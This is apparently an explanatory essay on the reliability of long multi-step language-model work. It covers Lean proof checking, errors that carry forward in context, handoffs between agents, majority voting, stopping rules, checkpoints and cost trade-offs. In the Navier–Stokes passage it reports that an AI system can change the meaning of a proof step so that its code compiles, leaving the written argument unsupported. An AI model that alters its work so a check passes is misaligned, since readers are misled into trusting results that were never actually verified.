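Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

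In that case no proof would pass, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof does pass. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

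*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, before the proof existed, and experts in number theory had vetted the version in Lean's library. Other statements are much harder to vet. The AI-written formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

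Lean's check also doesn't cover a version of the proof in ordinary language. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. An AI system can change the meaning of a step to make its code compile. The formal theorem still holds, but anyone relying on the written argument needs a separate check of it. For the Riemann hypothesis, a readable account is still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page draft from 22 November leaves thirteen of its ingredients unproved and relies on the Lean code for them.

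In a formal proof, people need to vet only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The model can state the intermediate results in any way, because the proof checker's kernel verifies that the final statement follows from them. The risk of a wrong specification therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps.

Most other tasks lack this property. If an agent reconciles accounts or rewrites a large program, each step may need its own definition of a correct result, and no final check shows that these definitions fit together. Even if every step is checked perfectly against its definition, the risk that a definition is wrong compounds over the chain, as errors in the steps do.

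## When steps are not separate: growing context, handoffs and real actions

Voting at every step requires work that divides into known steps, a state small enough to include in every call, answers that a program can compare, and actions that can wait until the vote is over. The Towers of Hanoi run met all four conditions. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may not meet any of them, because it works out each step as it goes and may later need anything it has already read. Two good fixes also rarely look alike, and running a command can change the files that later commands use.

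Such an agent usually keeps everything in one growing context, the text that the model reads before each reply. All the votes at a step then depend on the same text, including any mistakes in it.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly when asked to do only one of these. Their accuracy fell when they had to do both and carry the total forward. To test whether the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it caused the drop, the researchers filled the conversation with made-up answers in the usual format, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

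Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. This may be because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. A majority vote at every turn improved a mid-sized Gemma model only slightly.

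Showing the model only the most recent turns helped much more, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on older ones. Reasoning before answering also helped Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning doesn't always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Labelling the solution as wrong didn't fully restore the open-weight models' accuracy on most tasks. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy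 declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among fresh attempts steadily improved.

The two findings are compatible because a wrong total from an earlier turn is one number about finished work, while a wrong solution contains a whole line of argument about the current problem. Failed attempts at the current step are therefore more dangerous to leave in a reasoning model's context than earlier wrong totals, and a retry should normally start without them.

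### One wrong state, many wrong votes

A model can lose track of even simple state, such as a running count, and not recover. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 ledger records in a row and numbered each one. It never lost count in 20 runs, but it lost count in all 20 runs where a block of irrelevant text came before each record.

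In another test, Serval added ten to one of the numbers in the model's history. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the right count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Voting would probably not have caught the altered number. A hundred calls that read the same history would mostly continue from the same wrong number, and the vote would look almost unanimous. The calls can be perfectly independent once the text is fixed, because the text itself is the common cause. If the state is wrong with probability w, a wrong state always leads to a wrong answer, and a vote on a right state fails with probability V, the step fails with probability

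w + (1 − w)V.

More votes reduce V but not w. A wrong result also becomes part of the next state, so it can cause errors in later steps. This happened in the ledgers that Anchan and Sen used to test decomposition, where some transactions charge a percentage of the current balance as a fee. Late in the ledgers, 3 of 55 fees were wrong after a correct balance, and 283 of 340 were wrong after an incorrect one.

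Splitting work among several agents can make a wrong record more harmful. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* compared systems that divided the same five tax decisions among one, two, three or five workers. The paper's test replaced one decision with a wrong record that passed every format check. Accuracy fell from 72% to 41% with one worker, from 83% to 35% with two or three, and from 77% to 31% with five. The systems later replaced the bad record in about 78% of runs, but the replacement could be wrong too, and other workers had sometimes already used the bad one. A single agent with no coordinator fell only from 76% to 56%, but this smaller drop overstates its robustness, because its record was replaced after it had made the other decisions.

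Voting can recover from a bad state only if some voters have information from outside that state. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in a model's description of a simulated world. The false fact persisted when the model built each prediction on the previous one, but its influence faded when the model reasoned to the later state without feeding its predictions back in. LEAD used a similar remedy in Checkers Jumping by also starting some calls from earlier boards. A voter that can consult the original documents as well as the latest summary has the same advantage.

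### Long contexts against handoffs

If errors become more frequent as the context grows, a chain fails sooner than the compounding formula predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate as rising linearly with the number of steps. Suppose the rate starts at one in 1,000 and rises by one in 100,000 with each step. The chain then has an even chance of reaching about 285 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stayed at one in 1,000. Cutting the starting rate tenfold raises that figure only to about 360, because most of the errors come from the increase per step.

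An agent can avoid the rise by handing the work to a fresh call with a short note, but the note may leave something out. Anchan and Sen weigh these two costs. They measure the loss at a step as g = −ln(1 − ε), so that adding up the losses gives the negative logarithm of the chain's chance of success. The task description takes c₀ tokens, each step adds k more, and a handoff note takes s. At step t, a single agent reads c₀ + kt tokens, while a fresh agent that does one step reads c₀ + s + k. Let h be the loss from one handoff. Giving every step to a fresh agent is better when

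Σ [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] > (L − 1)h,

where the sum runs from step 2 to step L. The terms in the sum grow with t, while each handoff costs the same. If the terms eventually exceed h, there is one length beyond which fresh agents always win. If they never do, fresh agents that do one step each never win. When g rises in a straight line with slope λ, the condition becomes

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

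Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a ledger of transactions. The task takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note takes 300. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while a single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff reduces the chance of success by about 2%. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so fresh agents are more reliable for ledgers of 22 or more transactions.

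Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. In the same model, the best number of steps per agent in a long chain is about √(2h/(λk)), which is 4.5 here. The table applies the illustrative numbers to three designs.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent for each transaction | Fresh agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
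| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, splitting already wins at eight transactions, so the crossover at 22 applies only to the one-step design.

### The measured test

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on real runs of gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one and named it only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the effect of a handoff, they ran the same five transactions twice, once in the old conversation and once from a note.

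They used these measurements to predict a crossover at 10 transactions and a success rate for each design, with each agent in the split design handling five transactions. The table gives the results for 100 ledgers of each length. It leaves out the percentage fees because including them would count an inherited mistake again.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
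|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split design also got the exact final balance right more often, on 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, against 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. The predictions are very close, but all three lengths are beyond the predicted crossover, which could plausibly lie between 6 and 27 transactions. The runs therefore tested which design does better on long ledgers, not where the lead changes. The split design is still far from reliable at 100 transactions, where it got only 10% of ledgers right.

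How much a long context hurts depends on what it contains and what counts as a failure. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed near 5%, but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those replies still contained the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the question might have fixed them without a handoff.

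A single model can also hand work to itself. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model compresses its context after each stretch of reasoning and continues from the summary, which keeps the context short enough for the model to work well. The summary can still lose information, as a note to another agent can.

### The case for a single agent

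Anchan and Sen discuss two proofs that seem to rule out any benefit from splitting. Tran and Kiela's rests on the data processing inequality. If a summary M comes only from the full record H, it can't carry more information about the right answer Y than the record does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H).

Ao and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions. No network of delegates can beat one ideal decision-maker who sees everything, unless the delegates bring in new information.

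Both proofs are sound, but they apply to a reader that makes full use of a long record. If a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, Anchan and Sen's own formula also implies that splitting never helps. The dispute is therefore about how well a particular model reads a particular record, which can be measured.

Existing comparisons have mixed results. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which voting with a single model beat six automated multi-agent systems on nearly every task. However, on a task that buried investors' transactions in long price tables, a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen think this is because a fresh context can't help a model that already fails with a short one.

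Two tiers of research agents keep only about 54% of a single agent's findings, according to an estimate by He. The estimate comes mainly from 550 searches that each returned one result, which the agent mentioned in its next message 57% of the time. It probably overstates the loss, since an agent has good reason to ignore a useless result.

The extra tier gives the top agent a cleaner context. If each item it reads has a 1% chance of being wrong, an agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 37% chance of reading no errors, while one that reads ten summaries has a 90% chance. This comparison favors splitting because it assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding.

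He also examined 743,819 tool calls from sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agent passed work to another agent in only 7.8% of sessions with tool calls, usually near the start. The odds of delegating at a given point were about 3% lower when the context held twice as much material. So these systems don't delegate more as the context fills, which is when delegation helps in Anchan and Sen's model. The data are observational, so they can't show whether more delegation would have helped.

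In the ledger task, the sender knows that the receiver will need the balance, the open holds and the recent transactions. Notes listing these kept the balance intact 99 times out of 100 in the calibration runs. Nobody can write such a list for an open-ended investigation like the research tasks. Even at a 1% loss rate per handoff, a chain has only an even chance of completing 69 handoffs without a loss. Completing a million requires a loss rate below one in a million, which the Towers of Hanoi run achieved by passing on the complete position of the disks.

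### Counting answers that don't match

Voting on answers that are worded differently requires a way to decide which ones agree. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, groups equivalent answers, such as "42", "42.0" and "forty-two", before counting them.

Grouping can join too few answers or too many. Suppose 60% of answers are right, split evenly between two wordings, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. If the program fails to join the two wordings, the wrong answer wins by 40% to 30%. A program that joins too much can put a right answer and its opposite in one group because they differ by a single "not". It is safer to have each call fill in fixed fields, such as a country and a tax rate, and to vote on those. If the answers are themselves programs, they can be compared by their outputs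 on the same inputs, as in N-version programming.

Mouzouni also offers a way to test the combination of grouping and voting. A person checks the most common answer to each of n randomly chosen questions, and the "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school maths problems. This level accounts for the model's consistent mistakes, but 100 checks can certify at most 100/101, or about 99%, which is far below what each step in a long chain needs.

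Voting on an agent's actions is also difficult because several different next actions may all be good. One call may propose reading the error log first and another the source code, so the votes split even though neither proposal is wrong. Worse, voting on each step separately can combine parts of two incompatible plans, such as storing times in local time at one step and reading them as UTC at the next. For such work, it makes more sense to compare finished pieces than single actions.

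### How far apart to put the checks

Suppose an agent works through m steps, checks the result, and goes back to the last checkpoint if the check fails. If the check is perfect and each step fails independently with probability ε, a stretch succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^m. If each check costs as much as v steps, the expected cost of the whole chain, counted in steps, is

L · (1 + v/m) / (1 − ε)^m.

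The table gives the cost of 1,000 steps when ε is 1%.

| Steps between checks | Cost if checks are free | Cost if a check costs ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 11,111 |
| 10 | 1,106 | 2,211 |
| 25 | 1,286 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 2,732 | 3,005 |
| 1,000 (whole runs) | 23 million | 23 million |

When checks are resource-intensive, the best spacing between them is a few dozen steps. Repeating whole runs is impractical here, because only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps is perfect. Repetition becomes reasonable when a single run already succeeds fairly often, as coding agents do on many software issues. Even then, something must identify the good run, which VeriHarness did with only limited success.

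The tax experiment unexpectedly favoured redoing whole jobs. When the researcher forced the one-worker system to time out, it redid the full sequence of decisions until the result passed its consistency checks. Accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, and the system used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Systems that redid only part of the sequence did not improve. The experiment had only 40 test cases, so the result is worth following up but does not establish an effect.

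### Knowing when to go back

Going back to a checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint comes before the mistake. Shen and colleagues measured where 47 failed coding runs went wrong by restarting the agent many times from saved points. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before a certain file search and in none of 32 started after it. The search had turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program.

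The largest drop in the chance of success typically came about 28% of the way through a run, usually at an ordinary action such as reading a file. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so a check for bad edits would come too late. In 30 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss.

Language models were poor at finding these points by reading the record. Four OpenAI models tried to identify the first mistake, but the agent's chance of success didn't drop at about two thirds of the steps they picked. Two of the models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

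Shen and colleagues then estimated how much it would help to abandon a run and start again with the remaining steps. Restarting at the point chosen from their measurements raised expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge saw a mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. But finding these points took an average of 331 continuations per run, so the method shows how much a good warning signal would help but takes a lot of computation to use as one.

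### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can't undo an email or a payment by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Voting on proposed actions still works, because the system carries out only the winning one. Retrying is riskier, because if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay twice. Engineers guard against this by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. The most demanding check belongs just before an action that can't be undone.

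Repeating the same commands doesn't always restore the same state. Shen and colleagues could exactly replay only 70 of 94 recorded runs, even though the agents had worked in isolated containers without network access. The other 24 runs printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Restoring a saved copy of the state is therefore more reliable than repeating the commands.

Some mistakes that can't be rolled back can still be corrected later, as when a refund makes up for a wrong charge. This changes the arithmetic of long chains. Suppose a right state goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong state gets repaired with probability r. In the long run, repairs must balance new errors, so the state is right a fraction

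r / (r + ε)

of the time. If ε is 1% and r is 10%, the final state is right with a probability of about 91%, whether the chain has a thousand steps or a million. For 99%, r must be 99 times as large as ε.

Repairs, like checks, need information from outside the model's earlier output. In Serval's counting test, r was close to zero without the reminder and close to one with it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse. Bank statements, test results and original documents can supply that feedback if the agent consults them often enough.

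Repair can't stop harmful, permanent errors from compounding. If each step independently causes such an error with probability u, a chain of L steps succeeds with probability at most (1 − u)^L, however quickly the agent fixes its other errors.

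## Votes, longer thinking or a better model at equal cost

Voting, checking and repairing all require paying for extra computation. The same money could buy one longer attempt by the same model or a single attempt by a better one. The best choice depends mostly on which errors each option leaves.

### Several attempts or one long one

Reasoning models tend to become more accurate when they can write more before answering, but with diminishing returns. Let ε∞ be the error rate at a step after unlimited thinking. Anchan and Sen compare a vote among N attempts, each with the same thinking budget, with one attempt that has N times that budget. As N grows, the vote's error rate approaches F, the share of steps on which even an unlimited vote fails, while the long attempt's error rate approaches ε∞. With a large enough budget, voting is therefore more accurate if F is below ε∞ and less accurate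 if F is above it.

In their worked example, a thinking budget of b gives an error rate of 8% + 22% · e^(−b). The rate is 16.1% with one unit of thinking and approaches 8% as the budget grows. The table compares the two methods under the common-shock model, in which F = ρε.

| Total budget (N) | One attempt thinking N times as long | Vote of N, ρ = 0.2 | Vote of N, ρ = 0.4 | Vote of N, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
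| 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 8.0% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| Unlimited | 8.0% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.9% |

When the correlation ρ is 0.2, voting is ahead from three attempts on. When ρ is 0.8, voting never catches up, because F is 12.9%. The limits are equal when ρ is about 0.5.

In the middle case, where the correlation is 0.4, F is below ε∞, so voting must win once the budget is large enough, but the long attempt is still better at budgets of three and five. The theorem doesn't determine the budget at which voting overtakes the long attempt, or which method wins if F equals ε∞. Working out either requires the whole distribution of latent error rates.

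Someone who knows only ε and ρ can still use the upper bound on F. That bound was 3.1% in the earlier example, so a large enough vote beats longer thinking there whenever ε∞ is above 3.1%. Anchan and Sen haven't measured ε∞ for any model.

Neither method makes long chains reliable in this example. A chain has an even chance of completing 21 steps without an error if the error rate is 3.2% per step, and eight steps if it is 8%.

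### What happened when researchers tried both

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared separate attempts at maths and programming problems with repeated attempts in which the model could see one or more of its earlier solutions. Separate attempts did better for the same number of solutions.

The main problem was that models explored less once they had seen an answer. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B gave the same faulty argument twice in a row, answering 147 both times instead of 735. Longer contexts didn't seem to hurt accuracy, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged. But the models also thought for less time when they could see earlier solutions, so the two methods used different amounts of computation.

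Studies that did match token counts disagree. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher on GPQA-Diamond by refining one answer than by voting, at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. The paper also compares two ways of choosing among the same sampled solutions. Counting votes beat asking the model to judge the solutions in all four settings below 7 billion parameters, but there was no clear difference at 7 billion. Larger models may be better at judging their own work.

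Splitting a fixed budget also leaves each attempt with fewer tokens for thinking. If a step takes 500 tokens to work out, five attempts with 100 tokens each may all fail. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system 500 thinking tokens per question. A single agent averaged 39% across four models and two sets of questions, while independent attempts that shared the 500 tokens averaged 31%. A judge picked the final answer from those attempts, so a vote might have done better.

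### When a better model is worth its price

Without voting, a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete chains about ten times as long. With enough votes, only lowering F lengthens the chain. In the earlier worked example, 99.9% of steps fail 0.1% of the time and the rest fail 70% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The table shows two ways to improve that model.

| Model | Average error rate | Steps with an even chance, no voting | Steps with an even chance, unlimited votes |
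|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17% | 408 | 693 |
| Easy steps fail a tenth as often | 0.08% | 866 | 693 |
| Hard steps fail 40% of the time instead of 70% | 0.14% | 495 | No limit |

The first improvement more than doubles the length of a chain without voting but does not lengthen one with unlimited votes. The second barely changes the average error rate but reduces F to zero. A benchmark of single answers would rank the first model higher, although the second is better for a system that votes.

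Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, observed such a reversal on yes-or-no questions, where a less accurate model overtook another after voting. Liu also gives a test of whether voting is worth starting, which needs only two calls to the model on each of many questions with known answers. If exactly one answer is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, three votes will beat one on average, however difficulty varies across questions. Passing the test doesn't show that F is low enough for a long chain.

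On simple steps, a cheap model can be the better buy. Suppose a small model fails 1% of the time, a large one fails 0.01% of the time, and neither has any steps on which a vote would fail. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, the small model needs a lead of four votes, or about 4.1 calls per step. The large model needs a lead of two, or about two calls. Because the required lead depends on the logarithm of the error rate, the large model is worth only about twice the price per call, although it makes a hundredth of the errors. Without voting, the large model would have practically no chance of finishing.

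The order reverses on harder steps if the small model has more shared failures. If F is 5% for the small model and 0.5% for the large one, then even with unlimited voting the small model has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps, while the large one has the same chance of completing about 138.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) sampled a 70-billion-parameter model 30 times on each of 500 problems and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Even with this perfect selection, the model solved only 91.0% of the problems. On single attempts, two reasoning models were each about 20 percentage points more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller of the two did about as well as the larger in 21% of the running time, so a better model isn't always bigger or slower.

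*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the expected cost of one correct answer. It finds that light models are the best value on basic tasks, that complex tasks need reasoning models, and that common ways of spending more computation on each answer usually raise the cost per correct answer. This common measure is right if each answer is useful by itself, but it can mislead designers of long chains, where a wrong answer also wastes the work on all the other steps. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, three votes triple the cost and add less than 1% more right answers, but they raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 74%.

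### An audit of automated teams

Some frameworks spend the budget on a team of agents designed by another model. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these frameworks with a vote of five answers from one model. The table gives accuracy and total cost with GPT-5 on graduate-level science questions, advanced maths problems and a task the researchers created about stock trades.

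| System | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Maths (HLE-Maths) | Stock trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.1%, $7 | 29.9%, $34 | 48.5%, $147 |
| Vote of five | 87.4%, $46 | 33.9%, $116 | 57.0%, $478 |
| DyLAN | 82.3%, $38 | 35.5%, $115 | 61.3%, $1,190 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8%, $637 | 38.2%, $1,288 | 33.8%, $9,239 |
| AFlow | 84.1%, $275 | 32.7%, $785 | 56.9%, $901 |
| MaAS | 87.0%, $39 | 35.3%, $221 | 54.5%, $795 |
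| ADAS | 85.2%, $832 | 34.6%, $847 | 20.2%, $427 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5%, $42 | 37.6%, $147 | 63.0%, $910 |
| Team designed by experts | – | – | 96.5%, $555 |

With GPT-5, the vote also beat every framework on fixing software and on searching a collection of documents. But on the maths problems, MAS-Orchestra was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the vote at about 1.3 times the cost, so the paper's claim that voting consistently wins is too strong.

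Many of the frameworks amounted to expensive forms of voting. Half of the 14 final designs from AFlow just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously at once in more than 90% of cases, so they had no disagreements to discuss. MAS-Zero kept searching for better designs, but its verifier usually chose one of the earliest answers.

In the stock task, the model gets long price tables and must work out which investor could first have reached a profit target. In the team designed by experts, one agent identifies the investors and targets, others look up prices and do the calculations for each investor separately, and ordinary code compares the results. With GPT-5, this design was 39.5 percentage points more accurate than the vote and cost 16% more. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, it raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% and cut the cost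 by almost two thirds.

The experts already knew how to divide the problem, while the automated frameworks had to find a division. Some of the gain may also come from the code rather than from using several agents. The audit included no test of a single agent with the same code and instructions, so it can't separate these effects.

The audit's prices also show that switching to a better model can cost less than voting. On the science questions, voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.4% to 54.6% and its cost from $1.40 to $12.60. GPT-5, answering each question once, was right 87.1% of the time for a total of $7.24. GPT-OSS-120B was right 70.5% of the time for 19 cents. On software issues, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 43.9% to 57.1%, but the cost rose from $15 to $286.

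### Spending votes where answers disagree

A vote of fixed size wastes calls on easy steps. Adaptive voting instead collects answers only until they agree strongly enough. The Towers of Hanoi run used one such rule, which ended the vote when one answer led by a set number of votes.

Another stopping rule comes from Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. Before any votes, the rule treats every possible value of the leader's true share of their combined votes as equally likely. After the votes, the share has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a chosen level. At a level of 95%, four votes to none are enough, because the probability is then 1 − (½)⁵, or 96.9%. With one dissenting vote, the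 leader needs six votes.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes other rules, which stop sampling when the last few answers all agree, give more weight to confident answers, or divide one budget among many questions. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* proposes stopping after two attempts if the answer the model reaches by reasoning in words matches the answer from a program it writes.

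A race, which stops once one answer leads by a set number of votes, can take far fewer calls than a fixed vote. For example, a chain of 1,000 steps might have 990 with an error rate of 1% and ten with an error rate of 40%. For a 95% chance that the whole chain succeeds, a fixed vote large enough for the difficult steps takes about 160 calls at every step, or 160,000 in total. A race to a lead of 14 takes about 14 calls on an easy step and 70 on a difficult one, or about 15,000 in total.

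*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that, across 15 combinations of models and datasets, adaptive sampling reached 79.54% accuracy and a fixed 256 attempts reached 79.71%. Adaptive sampling gave harder questions more attempts and used 17.6% as many tokens as the fixed method.

A step with a close vote can still use up the budget, because the number of votes needed grows as 1/γ² as the margin γ shrinks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, show that a perfect scorer needs at most on the order of 1/γ attempts. For a margin of one percentage point, that means roughly 100 attempts with the scorer and 10,000 with voting. The scorer may need far fewer, since the right answer only has to appear once. If 30% of attempts are right, 13 attempts will include a right one 99% of the time. When votes remain close,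 a check is therefore usually a better use of money than more votes.

### What a stopping certificate means

Checking the count after every vote makes it more likely that a misleading lead will appear by chance. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule that controls this risk no matter how often the count is checked.

The rule treats each vote as a bet on a target answer, chosen in advance, against a rival. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of the current total on each vote. A vote for the target multiplies the money by 1 + λ, and a vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ. If the target is no more likely than the rival, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 units is at most one in 60. Reaching 60 is therefore strong evidence that the target is more likely. The full rule combines several values of λ and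 also limits the risk that a more common answer hasn't appeared yet.

On emergency-room questions with concentrated answers, the rule certified nearly every answer after about 12 attempts on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it took about 234 attempts.

The certificate shows that the target is the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. With a 5% error level, the rule has at most a 5% chance of certifying an answer that isn't modal. The chance that the certified answer is false can be much higher, because the modal answer may be wrong. Ota and colleagues make this distinction, as do Li and Long.

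### Unanimous and wrong

Adaptive voting uses the fewest votes when a model always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. With a 95% confidence threshold, Adaptive-Consistency stops after four matching votes, whether they are right or wrong. A stopping rule based only on the votes cannot distinguish the two cases, because the votes agree equally in both.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong. All eight answers from a model agreed on 746 exam questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

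Agreement within a single attempt is even weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the answers being compared all come from the same unfinished reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) simulates stopping a model as soon as three successive readings of its current answer agree with high confidence. Only 50.5% of those answers were right, compared with 90.7% when the model finished reasoning.

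To check unanimous answers, Wang and colleagues had the model search medical texts for evidence against its own answer and then answer again eight times. Depending on the test, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. The search found some errors that voting could not, but missed most of them. If such a search repaired 26.5% of the shared failures in a chain and made no correct steps wrong, the chain could be about 36% longer with the same chance of success.
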